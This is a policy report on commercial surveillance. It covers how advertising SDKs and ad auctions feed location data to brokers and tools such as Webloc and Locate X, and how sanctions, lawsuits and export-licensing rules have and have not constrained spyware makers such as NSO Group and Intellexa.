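A software development kit (SDK), code from an outside company that a developer builds into an app, can send out the identifier and the phone's location. The SDK can read whatever the app is allowed to read, so one inside a weather app can get the phone's GPS position. In August 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, announced its finding that some advertising companies' SDKs automatically pass on users' locations (EFF, 2026). Developers have little reason to object, because advertisers bid more for ad space when they know where the phone is.

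Companies can also get the data through the auction that decides which advert appears. The auction, which takes less than a second, sends a description of the phone to dozens or hundreds of companies so that they can bid, often including the phone's location and the owner's age and interests. Losing bidders receive the description too, so a company can join auctions just to collect data. *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), an investigation by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, estimates that auctions broadcast an average European's data a few hundred times a day.

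Brokers buy these records from many sources, including each other, and use the identifier to link records from the same phone. EFF traced part of the supply chain behind Locate X, a search tool from the American contractor Babel Street. Babel Street reportedly bought all its data from the broker Venntel, which got much of its data from its parent company, Gravy Analytics, which had bought access from three more brokers. Those three brokers' own sources are mostly unknown. People who let a game use their location could hardly have foreseen who would end up with the data.

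The last company in the chain adds the search tool. An analyst draws a boundary on a map, chooses the dates and gets a list of the phones recorded inside it. The analyst can then pick one and see where else it has been. According to a leaked sales document from 2021, Webloc covered 500 million devices and received new records every four to 24 hours. It offered three years of history, according to a 2023 contract document. The tool can also find phones that visited two places. In an example from the sales document, a search of areas in Italy and Romania returned 1,433 location records and identified two phones that had been in both countries.

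An agency that already knows a target's identifier may not need a broker to track them. Researchers at the University of Washington showed in 2017 that they could address an advert to one phone and set it to appear only near a chosen spot. When the advert appeared, they knew the phone was there. *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk*, a 2026 report by the Committee to Protect Journalists, quotes one of the researchers as saying the method still works in much the same way.

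### Finding the person behind the identifier

A phone usually spends the night at its owner's home and weekdays at the owner's workplace. Either place alone may fit hundreds of people, but few people share both. Imagine a city of a million people, with 200 living in one block of flats and 500 working in one office. If homes and jobs were unrelated, the average number of residents who also worked in that office would be:

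200 × 500 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.1

If a phone regularly moves between the two buildings, the chance that anyone else's does too is only about one in ten. The chance is higher in real cities, where colleagues sometimes live near each other, but a few evening trips would usually be enough to tell them apart.

De Montjoye and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, studied 15 months of mobile-phone records for 1.5 million people. Four points, each giving only the hour and the nearest phone mast, were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. Putting a name to a record still requires knowing from another source where the person was at those times, which an address register or a staff list often provides.

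Webloc's sellers presented identifying people as the product's purpose. The leaked document maps one phone's daytime and night-time locations in Singapore and says an analyst can safely deduce the home and workplace from them. It adds that Wi-Fi network names can reveal a surname, and suggests sending "ground forces" to a suspect's usual locations. There are also quicker ways to get a name. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, says advertising identifiers "offer no anonymity in the marketplace" because many businesses link them to names, addresses and phone numbers.

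Journalists have identified people using only the free samples that data brokers provide. The Belgian newspaper L'Echo obtained a sample of 100 million locations from about a million devices over two weeks in 2025. That is roughly seven locations a day for each device, but the reporters could still identify individuals, including a colleague. Testimony to the Oregon Legislature describes a larger sample of 3.6 billion coordinates, which included devices that probably belonged to American military and intelligence personnel at German airbases.

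Much of the data is inaccurate, as the advertising industry admits. Citizen Lab argues that the inaccuracy hardly matters when an agency is following one person, because the agency needs only that person's identifier to be in the data. Errors matter more when police start from a crime scene and ask which phones were there, since a wrong coordinate can place an innocent person at the scene.

### X-Mode and Locate X

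Muslim Pro is an app that reminds users when to pray and shows them the direction of Mecca. In November 2020 Motherboard, Vice's technology site, found that the app was sending users' precise locations to X-Mode, a broker whose clients included defence contractors and, through them, the US military. The app had been downloaded over 98 million times. Its makers ended the arrangement at once and said it had begun only four weeks earlier, according to Vice's *Muslim Pro Stops Sharing Location Data After Motherboard Investigation*.

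Motherboard's reporters also ran 2020 versions of other Muslim apps on a phone, intercepted the traffic, and confirmed that these apps had sent locations to X-Mode too. According to The Markup (2022), nobody had established which apps' data went to the contractors. Common Dreams (2020) reported that Motherboard knew of no military operation that had used such data.

Locate X's customers included a unit of the Iowa Air National Guard that carries out strikes with Reaper drones, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Military unit that conducts drone strikes bought location data from ordinary apps*. The Guard declined to say what it used the data for.

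Babel Street doesn't seem to have been strict about who could try the product. Krebs on Security (2024) describes a private investigator, working for the company Atlas, who was offered a free trial. The investigator used it to find the home addresses and daily movements of several New Jersey police officers, and to map the phones seen over time at a mosque in Dearborn, Michigan.

### Webloc's customers

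The Israeli company Cobwebs Technologies launched Webloc in 2020 as an add-on to Tangles, its program for searching social media. An American investment firm bought Cobwebs in 2023 and merged it with Penlink, a Nebraska company that makes wiretapping software for police.

| Customer | Known dates | Details |
|---|---|---|
| El Salvador's National Civil Police | Bought December 2020, used until at least January 2022 | $680,000 for Webloc and two other products, through a Mexican reseller |
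| Hungarian intelligence agencies | In use since early 2022, renewed March 2026 | Six Webloc licences in the latest round, through a Hungarian broker |
| US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | September 2025 to September 2026 | Up to $2.3 million for Webloc and Tangles |
| Austria's interior ministry | Confirmed as a customer in 2026 | Had bought Tangles in December 2024 for €847,000 |
| Agencies in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Israel, Mexico, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Reported November 2026 | Bloomberg's investigation, as Mackay summarises it |

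The evidence for Hungary comes from licence documents and anonymous intelligence sources. According to *Orbán's Spying Kit Revealed* (Panyi, 2026), the intelligence sources said the agencies could easily use the tool against journalists and opposition politicians, but offered no direct evidence that they had. Panyi had reason to take this possibility seriously because investigators had earlier found traces of Pegasus spyware on his phone.

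More is known about how American police use Webloc. Police in Tucson, Arizona, bought it to investigate sex trafficking and then used it on a series of burglaries and cigarette thefts. They searched for phones that had been near several of the crimes and found one that kept returning to the same apartment afterwards. They also used Webloc to monitor protests during visits by presidential candidates. In Texas, a reporter asked 80 public defenders' offices and a network of more than 60 immigration lawyers about Tangles, and none could point to a court record that mentioned it. Either police there rarely get useful evidence from it, or they don't tell the courts when they do.

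Penlink disputes Citizen Lab's findings without saying which countries or products they get wrong. In July 2026 it told CPJ that it vets customers outside the United States and refuses those "with a history of disregard for civil liberties". The Hungarian renewal is hard to reconcile with that policy, because Hungary's use of Pegasus against journalists had been public since 2021. The Saudi and Emirati sales may not conflict with it, because Cobwebs could have made them before the merger. Mackay doesn't say when those agencies bought the product.

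### How a data subscription differs from equipment

A location subscription covers any place where people use apps that supply the data, and new records keep arriving, whereas a camera has to be shipped and installed and records only the street it faces. Unlike spyware, the subscription doesn't require breaking into the phone. Jurre van Bergen, a technologist who has worked with Amnesty International, told CPJ that this kind of tracking leaves no trace on the phone, so victims can rarely prove that it happened.

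The agency can also follow people in other countries. One screen in the leaked Webloc document shows a phone's journey from Germany through Austria to Hungary. This removes some of the protection that distance used to give exiles. Basma Mostafa, an Egyptian journalist, has been followed and threatened in Berlin, where she lives. German reporters found her home and other places she visited in a broker's free sample of location data. She fears that the Egyptian authorities used such data to find her. Nobody has shown that they did, but a government could have obtained the sample as easily as the reporters did.

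Penlink can end a subscription by closing the account. Microsoft might also be able to intervene, since 219 of the 298 active servers that Citizen Lab linked to Cobwebs were in data centres connected with Microsoft's cloud. But customers may already have copies of the data, because a 2021 specification suggests that Webloc users could export the raw records as a file.

### The argument that the data are lawfully available

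American agencies say they may buy what any company can buy. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told senators in March 2026 that the bureau purchases "commercially available information that's consistent with the Constitution" and with the law on electronic communications, FedScoop (2026) reported. He said it had produced valuable intelligence. Senator Tom Cotton defended the purchases as legitimate, according to The Washington Times (2026). Penlink says its customers use its tools to find kidnapped children and fight human trafficking.

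In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required the government to get a warrant before tracking a phone through its mobile carrier. The Intercept (2021) calls advertising data a "convenient loophole" in that rule. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* recounts an analogy from Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who compares the purchases to police paying a landlord for a spare key instead of asking a judge for a search warrant. The comparison is apt for phone owners who never knowingly agreed to the sale. In one case against a broker that sold to government, the FTC found that owners had not given the in-app consent that agencies would cite in their defense.

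Even if the purchases are constitutional, agencies have broken other rules in making them. The Department of Homeland Security's own 2023 review found that ICE, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and the Secret Service had violated federal law in how they bought and used location data. ICE said it stopped using the data late that year, then bought Webloc in 2025. ICE was due to brief Senator Ron Wyden's office on its purchases in February 2026 but cancelled the day before, according to Techdirt's *Docs Expose CBP's Use Of Ad Data To Track People's Movements*.

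### What the controls stopped

Apple and Google are best placed to restrict this trade because together they control the identifiers and the main app stores. Both banned X-Mode's code in December 2020, and when Motherboard later tested the Muslim apps, the current versions no longer sent data to X-Mode. Apple also makes apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps. Citizen Lab found that this had restricted brokers' access to locations, and that Google's changes to Android had done much less. Brokers responded by concentrating on apps that need a location to work, such as weather and navigation apps, and by estimating a phone's city from its internet address. Google has less incentive to restrict advertising auctions because it runs them too. In 2026, after settling a lawsuit, it introduced a setting that it says limits what the auctions reveal, but users have to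 turn it on.

The FTC has acted against individual brokers. In January 2024 it proposed its first order restricting a broker's location sales, against X-Mode's successor, Outlogic, and finalized it that April, according to CodaMail's *Location & Geolocation Data Brokers*. Later orders covered other brokers. Penlink now says its suppliers filter out hospitals, schools and religious institutions, as the FTC requires. If they do, an analyst can no longer list the phones inside a mosque, but the phones' night-time locations remain, so the same worshippers are still easy to find at home. The January 2025 order against Gravy Analytics and Venntel also made exceptions for national security and law enforcement, the uses at issue here.

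The US Justice Department's bulk data rule, which took effect in April 2025, bars American companies from selling precise locations for more than 1,000 US devices to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or to buyers under their control. Other foreign buyers must promise not to resell the data to any of these countries or buyers. The rule would not have stopped any known Webloc sale, because none of the customers is on this list, and it doesn't protect people with no connection to the United States, such as Mostafa.

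Ad auctions are harder to police than direct data sales. In January 2025, two privacy groups complained to the FTC that Google's auctions had sent Americans' data to companies in China and Russia, violating a 2024 law. By August 2026, they had received no substantive response.

European data-protection law is stricter. It requires companies to use personal data only for the purpose they gave when collecting it, so an app probably couldn't lawfully pass on advertising data for surveillance. But enforcement is weak. Hungary's data-protection authority didn't answer Panyi's questions, and security agencies fall partly under separate national laws. Citizen Lab sent 96 freedom-of-information requests across Europe, and no agency confirmed using Webloc. Of 44 British police forces, 39 would neither confirm nor deny using it. The clearest success was at Europol, the EU's police agency, whose data-protection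 office blocked a purchase from an unnamed Israeli intelligence supplier after reading the terms.

*It Is Time to Ban the Sale of Precise Geolocation* (Uren, 2026) proposes banning sales to any buyer, so regulators would not have to judge each one. A ban would protect soldiers as well as exiles. An American law would apply to Penlink and many of the brokers, but a foreign company could still collect location data from the ad auctions unless the auctions stopped broadcasting it.

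## Spyware: what sanctions, lawsuits and purchasing bans changed

Commercial spyware reveals more than a phone's location history, because it lets an agency read the phone's messages, including encrypted ones, and switch on its microphone and camera. Its makers build it for governments, so police forces that buy it aren't repurposing it. But governments have tried harder to restrict spyware than any other surveillance product, so it is the best test of what restrictions can achieve.

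Some spyware makers started with ordinary software. The founders of NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the spyware Pegasus, had earlier run a company that let phone-support staff take control of a customer's handset with the customer's permission. Pegasus gave its operators the same kind of control without the owner's permission. Programmers at the Italian firm Hacking Team had written a free tool for inspecting network traffic.

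In 2021 the Pegasus Project, an investigation by 16 media outlets, examined a leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's customers had apparently selected as targets. The reporters identified the people behind more than 1,000 of the numbers, including 189 journalists and over 600 politicians and officials, according to *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (Feldstein and Kot, 2023). A number's presence on the list doesn't prove that the phone was infected.

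### From a software flaw to a government agency

The supply chain begins with someone who finds a flaw that a phone's maker hasn't fixed. A broker may buy the flaw and resell it. A developer combines several flaws with software that collects the phone's data, and a reseller often arranges the contract with a police or intelligence agency.

Security flaws in the newest phones are expensive. Recorded Future's *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web* cites buyers offering up to $20 million for a single way into a phone. People in the trade told researchers for the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* project that each broker adds 10 to 15 per cent, so three brokers in a row would raise the price by 33 to 52 per cent. Resellers also raise the price. One of them, MATIC, added nearly $1.5 million when it sold Pegasus to Poland's anti-corruption bureau.

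Resellers can get a product past a legal barrier or hide where it came from. Bangladesh bans direct trade with Israel, but in 2018 it acquired Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) identified ten companies that resold Pegasus to government buyers in Mexico, apparently under misleading contracts that concealed both the product and NSO's name, so an official checking such a contract against a list of banned suppliers would have found no match.

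Graham and her co-authors mapped 561 companies, investors and individuals in 46 countries, up from 435 in 42 countries in the Atlantic Council's first count a year earlier. Only 43 of the 130 new entries date from 2024, and the researchers had missed many of the rest in the first count, so the increase overstates the market's growth.

### Customers who changed supplier

Feldstein and Kot found that at least 74 governments bought spyware or phone-extraction tools from companies between 2011 and 2023. They class 44 of these governments as autocracies and 30 as democracies. Companies based in Israel or connected to it supplied 56 of the 74. The total includes governments that bought only extraction tools, which require the police to already hold the phone, so the number that bought spyware must be lower.

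Hacking Team and the German company FinFisher once led the spyware market. In 2015, when 41 countries were using Hacking Team's products, somebody stole and published 400 gigabytes of its emails, invoices and code. The company changed owners, became Memento Labs and has won few new clients. German authorities raided FinFisher, which was insolvent and had shut down by March 2022. Governments that had bought from the two companies turned to NSO, Cytrox (the developer of Predator spyware) and Candiru.

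Feldstein and Kot conclude that if one supplier is sanctioned, another will fill the gap. Their inventory is strong evidence that customers can switch suppliers, but weaker evidence about sanctions, because sanctions did not cause Hacking Team or FinFisher to fail. Some customers may also have left because NSO had a better product. Cutting off one supplier can leave a target exposed to another. In 2021 Citizen Lab found Pegasus and Predator on the phone of the Egyptian opposition politician Ayman Nour at the same time, each operated by a different government customer.

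Small firms and freely available code make up a cheaper tier below these companies. One hacking group in Pakistan lightly modified a free program and used it against officials and activists. Unlike Pegasus, which can infect a phone without its owner doing anything, these tools usually depend on tricking the target into installing something, so a careful person has some chance of avoiding them.

### The case for lawful use

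Governments have a serious argument for buying spyware. A phone company can give the police a suspect's call records, but it can't read messages that only the sender's and recipient's phones can decrypt. Spyware reads them on the phone itself. NSO says it sells only to intelligence and law-enforcement agencies. Even rich states buy some of these tools from private companies, as Bromley and Maletta point out, so a complete ban would deprive their own investigators of some tools.

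International law allows some targeted surveillance. According to Feldstein and Kot, an agency may target a specific person suspected of a serious crime or of posing a grave threat to national security, but only if less intrusive methods have failed or would clearly fail. The agency must also limit how long the surveillance lasts and how much data it collects.

The last condition is the hardest to meet because spyware gives access to everything on a phone. Poland's anti-corruption bureau had Pegasus installed on Krzysztof Brejza's phone while he was running the opposition's election campaign. He told Rijtano (2026), in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, that the operators took 85,000 messages covering ten years and that state television broadcast altered versions of them. Dunja Mijatović, then the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, thought it "virtually unimaginable"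 that using Pegasus could satisfy the European Court of Human Rights.

Many governments disagree, and they buy spyware as well as regulate it. This helps explain why they have mostly restricted particular companies and left spyware itself legal.

### NSO on the Entity List

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and Candiru on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) said that foreign governments had used the two companies' spyware against officials, journalists and activists, sometimes in other countries. Suppliers now needed a licence to provide either company with goods or software covered by US export rules, which the department would normally refuse.

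Feldstein and Kot credit the listing with driving NSO to the verge of bankruptcy, the largest effect anyone has attributed to a single measure against spyware. But the listing came less than four months after the Pegasus Project, which also gave lenders and customers reason to back away from NSO, and nobody has separated the effects of the two.

NSO's listing, like Tiandy's, didn't stop the company from selling to foreign governments. Listing also doesn't stop Americans from investing in a company. In early 2025 an American firm, Integrity Partners, invested in Candiru, which was still listed. Graham and colleagues call this an enforcement gap, but the gap is in the rule, because export controls don't cover investment. Treasury sanctions would cover it, because they bar Americans from dealing with a target as well as freezing its American assets.

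Of these firms, only FinFisher closed, and it was based in the one country whose investigators could search its offices. This suggests, though one case can't establish it, that a spyware maker's own government is a greater threat to it than a foreign blacklist.

### The 2023 purchasing order and Paragon

In March 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that barred federal agencies from operational use of commercial spyware that posed significant security risks to the United States or that foreign governments were likely to misuse. The administration said that more than 50 US government staff around the world had been targeted with spyware.

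The order still let agencies buy spyware that they judged to pose neither risk, which gave companies that hoped for American contracts a reason to be careful about their other customers. No one has published a count of the purchases the order prevented, so the clearest evidence of its effect is a single contract.

In September 2024 ICE, the immigration agency that later bought Webloc, signed a $2 million contract with the American subsidiary of Paragon, an Israeli spyware maker. The White House questioned whether the deal complied with the order, and ICE suspended it within weeks. ICE lifted the suspension at the end of August 2025, under President Donald Trump, so the order had delayed the purchase by almost eleven months.

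AE Industrial Partners, an American investment firm, put money into Paragon in late 2024, which may have eased some of the security objections. But Paragon's record with foreign customers got worse in 2025, when Citizen Lab found evidence that its spyware had been used against people in Italy. Under the order's test of foreign misuse, the case for buying from Paragon was weaker when ICE resumed the contract than when it signed it.

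### Intellexa: the fall and return of Predator

The US government acted more steadily against Intellexa, the group of companies that sells Predator spyware. The Commerce Department added it to the Entity List in July 2023. The Treasury sanctioned Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, along with one other person and five companies in March 2024, then five more people and another company that September.

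Recorded Future tracks the servers that Predator's customers use. Its *Predator Spyware Resurfaces* describes a sharp decline in Predator activity in 2024 after the sanctions and public reporting. By September, six months after the first Treasury sanctions, the servers were back, and the Democratic Republic of Congo appeared to be a new client, as The Record reported. Recorded Future's *Predator Still Active, with New Client and Corporate Links Identified* (2025) covers individual operators over the next year.

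| Suspected operator | Activity that Recorded Future observed |
|---|---|
| Democratic Republic of Congo | Stopped about two weeks after the company wrote about it in September 2024 |
| Angola | Stopped at around the same time, resumed in early 2025 |
| Mozambique | Began in the first half of 2024, still active in June 2025 |
| An Eastern European country, unnamed | Ran only from August to November 2024, possibly as a test |
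| Iraq | New evidence of use in late 2025 |

Recorded Future attributes the halts mainly to its own reporting. For Congo, the dates don't show whether the reporting or the sanctions caused the halt, because the Treasury announced its second round of sanctions in the same month. Recorded Future thinks the sanctions may have caused the Eastern European operator to stop. Mozambique's operator started at about the time of the first sanctions and continued through the second round.

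In June 2025, Predator activity was still below its earlier level, CyberScoop reported. This is the best measurement of what sanctions did to any spyware product, but all the data comes from one company, which also owns The Record. The data also covers only the servers researchers can find, and Predator's operators responded to exposure by adding another layer of servers and choosing less recognisable web addresses. Some of the fall may therefore be due to better hiding.

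Intellexa also seems to have replaced parts of its corporate structure quickly after the first Treasury sanctions on 5 March 2024. Recorded Future linked four more companies to the group, and their websites all went live between 8 and 26 March. One of the four, registered in Dubai, probably shipped products to customers. The timing could be a coincidence, since somebody must have planned the companies earlier, but after the sanctions Intellexa needed new firms with no public connection to it.

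According to Recorded Future, sanctions make it harder for spyware companies to get technology and technical support, and may push their staff to use personal devices and informal suppliers. Relying on these makes leaks and break-ins more likely, and a leak harmed Hacking Team more than any regulator did.

On 30 December 2025 the Treasury removed three of the seven people from its sanctions list: Merom Harpaz, Andrea Gambazzi and Sara Hamou. The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa* identifies Harpaz as a former top executive, Gambazzi as the owner of a company that processed the group's payments, and Hamou as a specialist in offshore companies. The Treasury called the decision part of its "normal administrative process", according to The Hacker News (2025). Natalia Krapiva of the digital-rights group Access Now asked what evidence there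 was that the three had stopped working with Intellexa. The companies stayed on the list, and Bloomberg Government's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on 'Predator' Spyware* (2025) describes the decision as a partial reversal.

### WhatsApp v. NSO

WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, sued NSO in 2019 for using its servers to attack about 1,400 users. Judge Phyllis Hamilton in California found NSO liable in December 2024, and in May 2025 a jury awarded $167 million in punitive damages. In October 2025 Hamilton ruled the sum excessive and cut it to $4 million, but she also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp's users (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). NSO appealed.

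With compensation for WhatsApp's own costs, the total came to about $4.4 million, roughly three times MATIC's markup on one sale to Poland. A company that sells to governments can afford that, so the injunction became the more important part of the judgment. But the injunction protects only WhatsApp, and NSO can look for flaws in other apps.

Enforcing it has proved difficult. In June 2026 Meta said that NSO was still targeting WhatsApp users (Bell, 2026, *WhatsApp says spyware maker NSO Group is still targeting its users*), and WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. Its evidence was a statement from one Meta investigator, who had found 23 new accounts that resembled earlier NSO test accounts and were connected to servers Meta attributes to NSO.

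On 16 October, Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, reports that she found the evidence insufficient and said WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by withholding detail. WhatsApp had feared that explaining its detection methods would help spyware makers avoid them. Apple dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 for much the same reason. A court could let only the judge and a few lawyers see the evidence, but that group would normally have to include the defendant's lawyers.

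Victims have had less success in court than platforms. Pegasus operators attacked the phones of Carlos Dada and his colleagues at El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet, at least 226 times in 2020 and 2021. The journalists sued NSO in California because the attacks had used servers there. A judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction on 30 September 2026 (Smalley, 2026, *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*). An appeals court had set aside an earlier dismissal. The journalists will appeal again, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

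An NSO spokesman said in October 2025 that an American investment group had put tens of millions of dollars into the company and taken control of it. A buyout in 2019 had valued NSO at about $1 billion. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that six years of scandal, blacklisting and litigation had destroyed most of the company's value. The sale left NSO on the Entity List but gave it American owners who could lobby for its removal.

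### Europe in late 2026

A Greek court issued Europe's first criminal convictions of spyware sellers on 26 February 2026. It convicted Dilian and three other people linked to Intellexa of offences that included illegal access to computer systems. They face up to eight years in prison, but the court suspended the sentences pending appeal. One of the victims, the journalist Thanasis Koukakis, had sought a ruling for almost five years, Rijtano reports. In July eight victims sued Intellexa for €1 million each, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026).

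Nobody has established who ordered the surveillance. In July, the Greek broadcaster Skai reported on a court document in which Dilian said he had sold Predator lawfully to the Greek state. Two opposition parties asked prosecutors to investigate the claim. If he is right, the court convicted the supplier without the customer being identified.

Elsewhere the customers are better protected. Victims in Spain and Hungary can't obtain basic facts about their cases because the authorities cite national security, and criminal investigations in Poland are moving slowly. Italy's parliamentary intelligence committee found the surveillance of three activists lawful, which the activists dispute. In June 2023 the European Parliament recommended a fund for victims' legal costs and a laboratory to examine their phones. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the committee that wrote the proposals, told Rijtano that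 "nothing has been done".

Britain and France lead the main international effort, the Pall Mall Process, which they began in 2024. It produced a voluntary code of practice for states in 2025 and is working on one for industry. The Atlantic Council wants participating governments to certify brokers and resellers that disclose their suppliers and owners, and to give them faster licences and a better chance of winning contracts. This might appeal to a reseller that wants British or French business, but it offers nothing to one whose customers pay it to hide where the product came from.

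### Displaced or more expensive?

One interpretation of this record is that sanctions only move the trade around, because demand stays the same, customers switch suppliers, and sanctioned companies reappear under other names. The investment figures seem to support this. Graham and colleagues counted 31 American investors in spyware companies in 2024, up from 11, even though American pressure was at its height that year. But they counted investors, not dollars, and some of the money went to companies that were not under sanctions, such as Paragon. Sanctions may have steered investors towards suppliers with cleaner records, which was part of their purpose.

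The other reading is that sanctions made the business costlier and riskier, and failed only where governments didn't keep them up. Bromley and Maletta say that export controls and sanctions have "yielded significant results". NSO's near-bankruptcy and the lower level of Predator activity support this reading, as does the fact that ICE revived its Paragon contract and the Treasury removed the three names only after the administration changed. But Predator's servers had returned by September 2024, while the United States was still adding sanctions, so a lack of persistence can't explain every failure.

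Sanctions, lawsuits and purchasing bans weakened NSO and Intellexa, but they seem to have had less effect on the spyware market as a whole. Nobody has shown that fewer people had spyware on their phones as a result. To show that, researchers would need to count infections across all suppliers, and victims rarely find out that they have been targeted.

Phone makers can hinder spyware developers regardless of who is in government. People in the trade told the Atlantic Council's researchers that buyers concentrate on the same few flaws in iPhones and Android phones, and that brokers sometimes sell one flaw to several developers. When Apple or Google fixes such a flaw, every developer that relied on it has to find or buy another, including those under no sanctions.

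## Export licensing: what the rules cover and what they miss

The United States sanctioned NSO and Intellexa only after their customers had used spyware against journalists and officials. Export licensing lets a government examine a sale beforehand and refuse it. But exporters need a license only for certain products, and most cameras, plate readers and face-recognition programs aren't among them.

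### How officials decide on a licence

The exporter first checks its product against a control list, which describes items by technical features, not brand. If the product matches an entry, the exporter applies to its national licensing authority. According to guidelines that Bromley and Maletta summarise, the application should describe the item and its intended use, and name the buyer and, if different, the end user. Officials then judge how likely the end user is to misuse the item or pass it on. They can grant the licence, refuse it, or attach conditions, such as a limit on who may use the item.

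A product that matches no entry on the control list usually skips all the later licensing steps. Exporters check their own products against the list, so officials may never hear of the sale.

Europe's main law is *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), usually called the Dual-Use Regulation. It sets common rules but leaves each decision to national authorities, which must consider human rights, the intended use and the risk of diversion. The EU's rules on arms exports are stricter and require authorities to refuse a licence where there is a "clear risk" that the buyer will use the item for internal repression. Officials deciding on dual-use items only have to consider the arms-export criteria. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) calls this duty to consider them too weak to stop exports to likely abusers.

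### The control list

The list's surveillance entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that has coordinated controls on military and dual-use items since 1996. Its members include the United States, Russia and almost every EU country, but not China. All members must agree to any change, and each state then applies the list through its own law. The EU's guidelines sort the surveillance entries into six categories.

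| Category | Added to the list | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptanalysis | Before 2012 | Tools that break encryption or unlock devices |
| Telecommunications interception | 2012 | IMSI-catchers and fake Wi-Fi hotspots |
| Internet surveillance | 2013 | Systems that index and search the traffic on a national network |
| Intrusion software | 2013 | Systems that create, deliver or control spyware |
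| Communication monitoring | 2019 | Police software for analysing intercepted calls and messages |
| Forensic tools | 2019 | Devices that get past a phone's lock and copy its data |

Almost as soon as the wording on intrusion software was added in 2013, security researchers complained that it also described their own work, such as reporting a newly found flaw to the company that could fix it. In 2017 the members added notes exempting such reports. The notes didn't clearly exempt the tools that companies use to test their own defences by simulating an attack, and some governments seem to require licences for the more advanced ones.

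That dispute helps explain why states have been wary of listing ordinary products. In an October 2024 commentary, SIPRI pointed out that the EU's dual-use list contains no surveillance tool with a real civilian use. The surveillance tools added since 2013 are all "single-use" products made for police and intelligence agencies. The European Commission had proposed extending the controls to biometric tools, but industry and some member states resisted.

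The Wassenaar members are unlikely to add face recognition now, because Russia can block any new entry and agreement has become harder since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The EU could act without them. In September 2025 the Commission added items to the EU list that the international groups had not agreed on, and Bromley and Maletta regard this as a precedent for new surveillance categories.

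### The EU's definition and the catch-all clause

The Dual-Use Regulation also has a catch-all clause, Article 5, for surveillance products that aren't on the list. It covers cyber-surveillance items, defined as dual-use items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural ..." by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems.

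The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) explain that a product is "specially designed" if covert surveillance was the main purpose of its development, even if it has other uses. They describe surveillance as covert when people can't objectively expect it, and so have no chance to avoid it or change how they behave.

An exporter of such an item needs a licence if the authority tells it that the buyer may use the item for internal repression or serious human-rights violations. If the exporter's own checks reveal that the buyer intends such a use, it must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

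The second route depends on companies reporting their own customers. Under the guidelines, it applies only when an exporter has "positive knowledge" of the intended misuse, not when misuse is merely possible. A company that asks few questions is less likely to have that knowledge, and one that reports its suspicions may lose the sale. To prevent wilful ignorance, the guidelines require exporters to take steps to find out. Germany's export authority warns in a leaflet, quoted by Human Rights Watch, that "passivity does not protect".

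Sources disagree about how much checking exporters must do. *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5* (Helder, Klaui and colleagues, 2024), a law-firm briefing on the guidelines, says that exporters must examine each transaction in detail. Human Rights Watch says that the guidelines call for such checks but don't require them. Each is partly right. The regulation obliges exporters to screen their transactions, but the guidelines only "encourage" particular checks, such as researching human rights in the destination country or looking for signs that a reseller will divert the product.

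Governments and exporters have hardly used the clause. As of September 2025, Bromley and Maletta knew of no report of an authority telling an exporter to apply for a licence under it, or of an exporter coming forward. By October 2024, five member states had adopted automatic licensing requirements under a related provision. The member states can also agree to control a new kind of item together, but they had never done so.

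### Cameras, faces and number plates

The guidelines give cameras that film people in public spaces, even high-resolution ones, as an example of what the definition leaves out, because these cameras don't collect data from an information or telecommunication system. Human Rights Watch, however, lists video surveillance among the technologies that the catch-all clause might cover. Under the guidelines, the clause would not have required Bosch to notify anyone even if it had existed when the company sold its 8,000 cameras to Iran.

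According to the guidelines, cameras combined with artificial intelligence or big-data software could still meet the definition as a complete system. This would matter for an integrator that ships a finished police command centre from Europe, but less where a local company such as Rasadco buys the parts separately and assembles them in the buyer's country, because no one then exports the whole system.

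Face recognition is a borderline case. The guidelines note its ordinary uses, such as confirming identity, and say that it doesn't automatically fall within the definition. Software that analyses stored video "could" fall within it, but only if its developers designed it specially for covert surveillance. SIPRI doubts that software fed by visible street cameras can meet that condition, since people can see they are being filmed.

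The guidelines give the opposite argument some support, because they accept that surveillance in a public place can be covert when the operator uses the data for a purpose that people don't know about. A metro passenger may notice the camera without suspecting that software is listing her travelling companions. But the main-purpose test still applies, and a company that sells the same matching engine to banks and police can say it designed the engine for identification in general.

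Plate readers aren't among the unlisted products that the guidelines discuss, and they fit the definition even less well. They photograph roads, usually in plain view, and their makers can say the readers were designed for tolls and speeding fines. The definition also covers only the surveillance of people. According to the guidelines, it excludes the surveillance of objects as such, so a maker could argue that its product monitors cars, not people.

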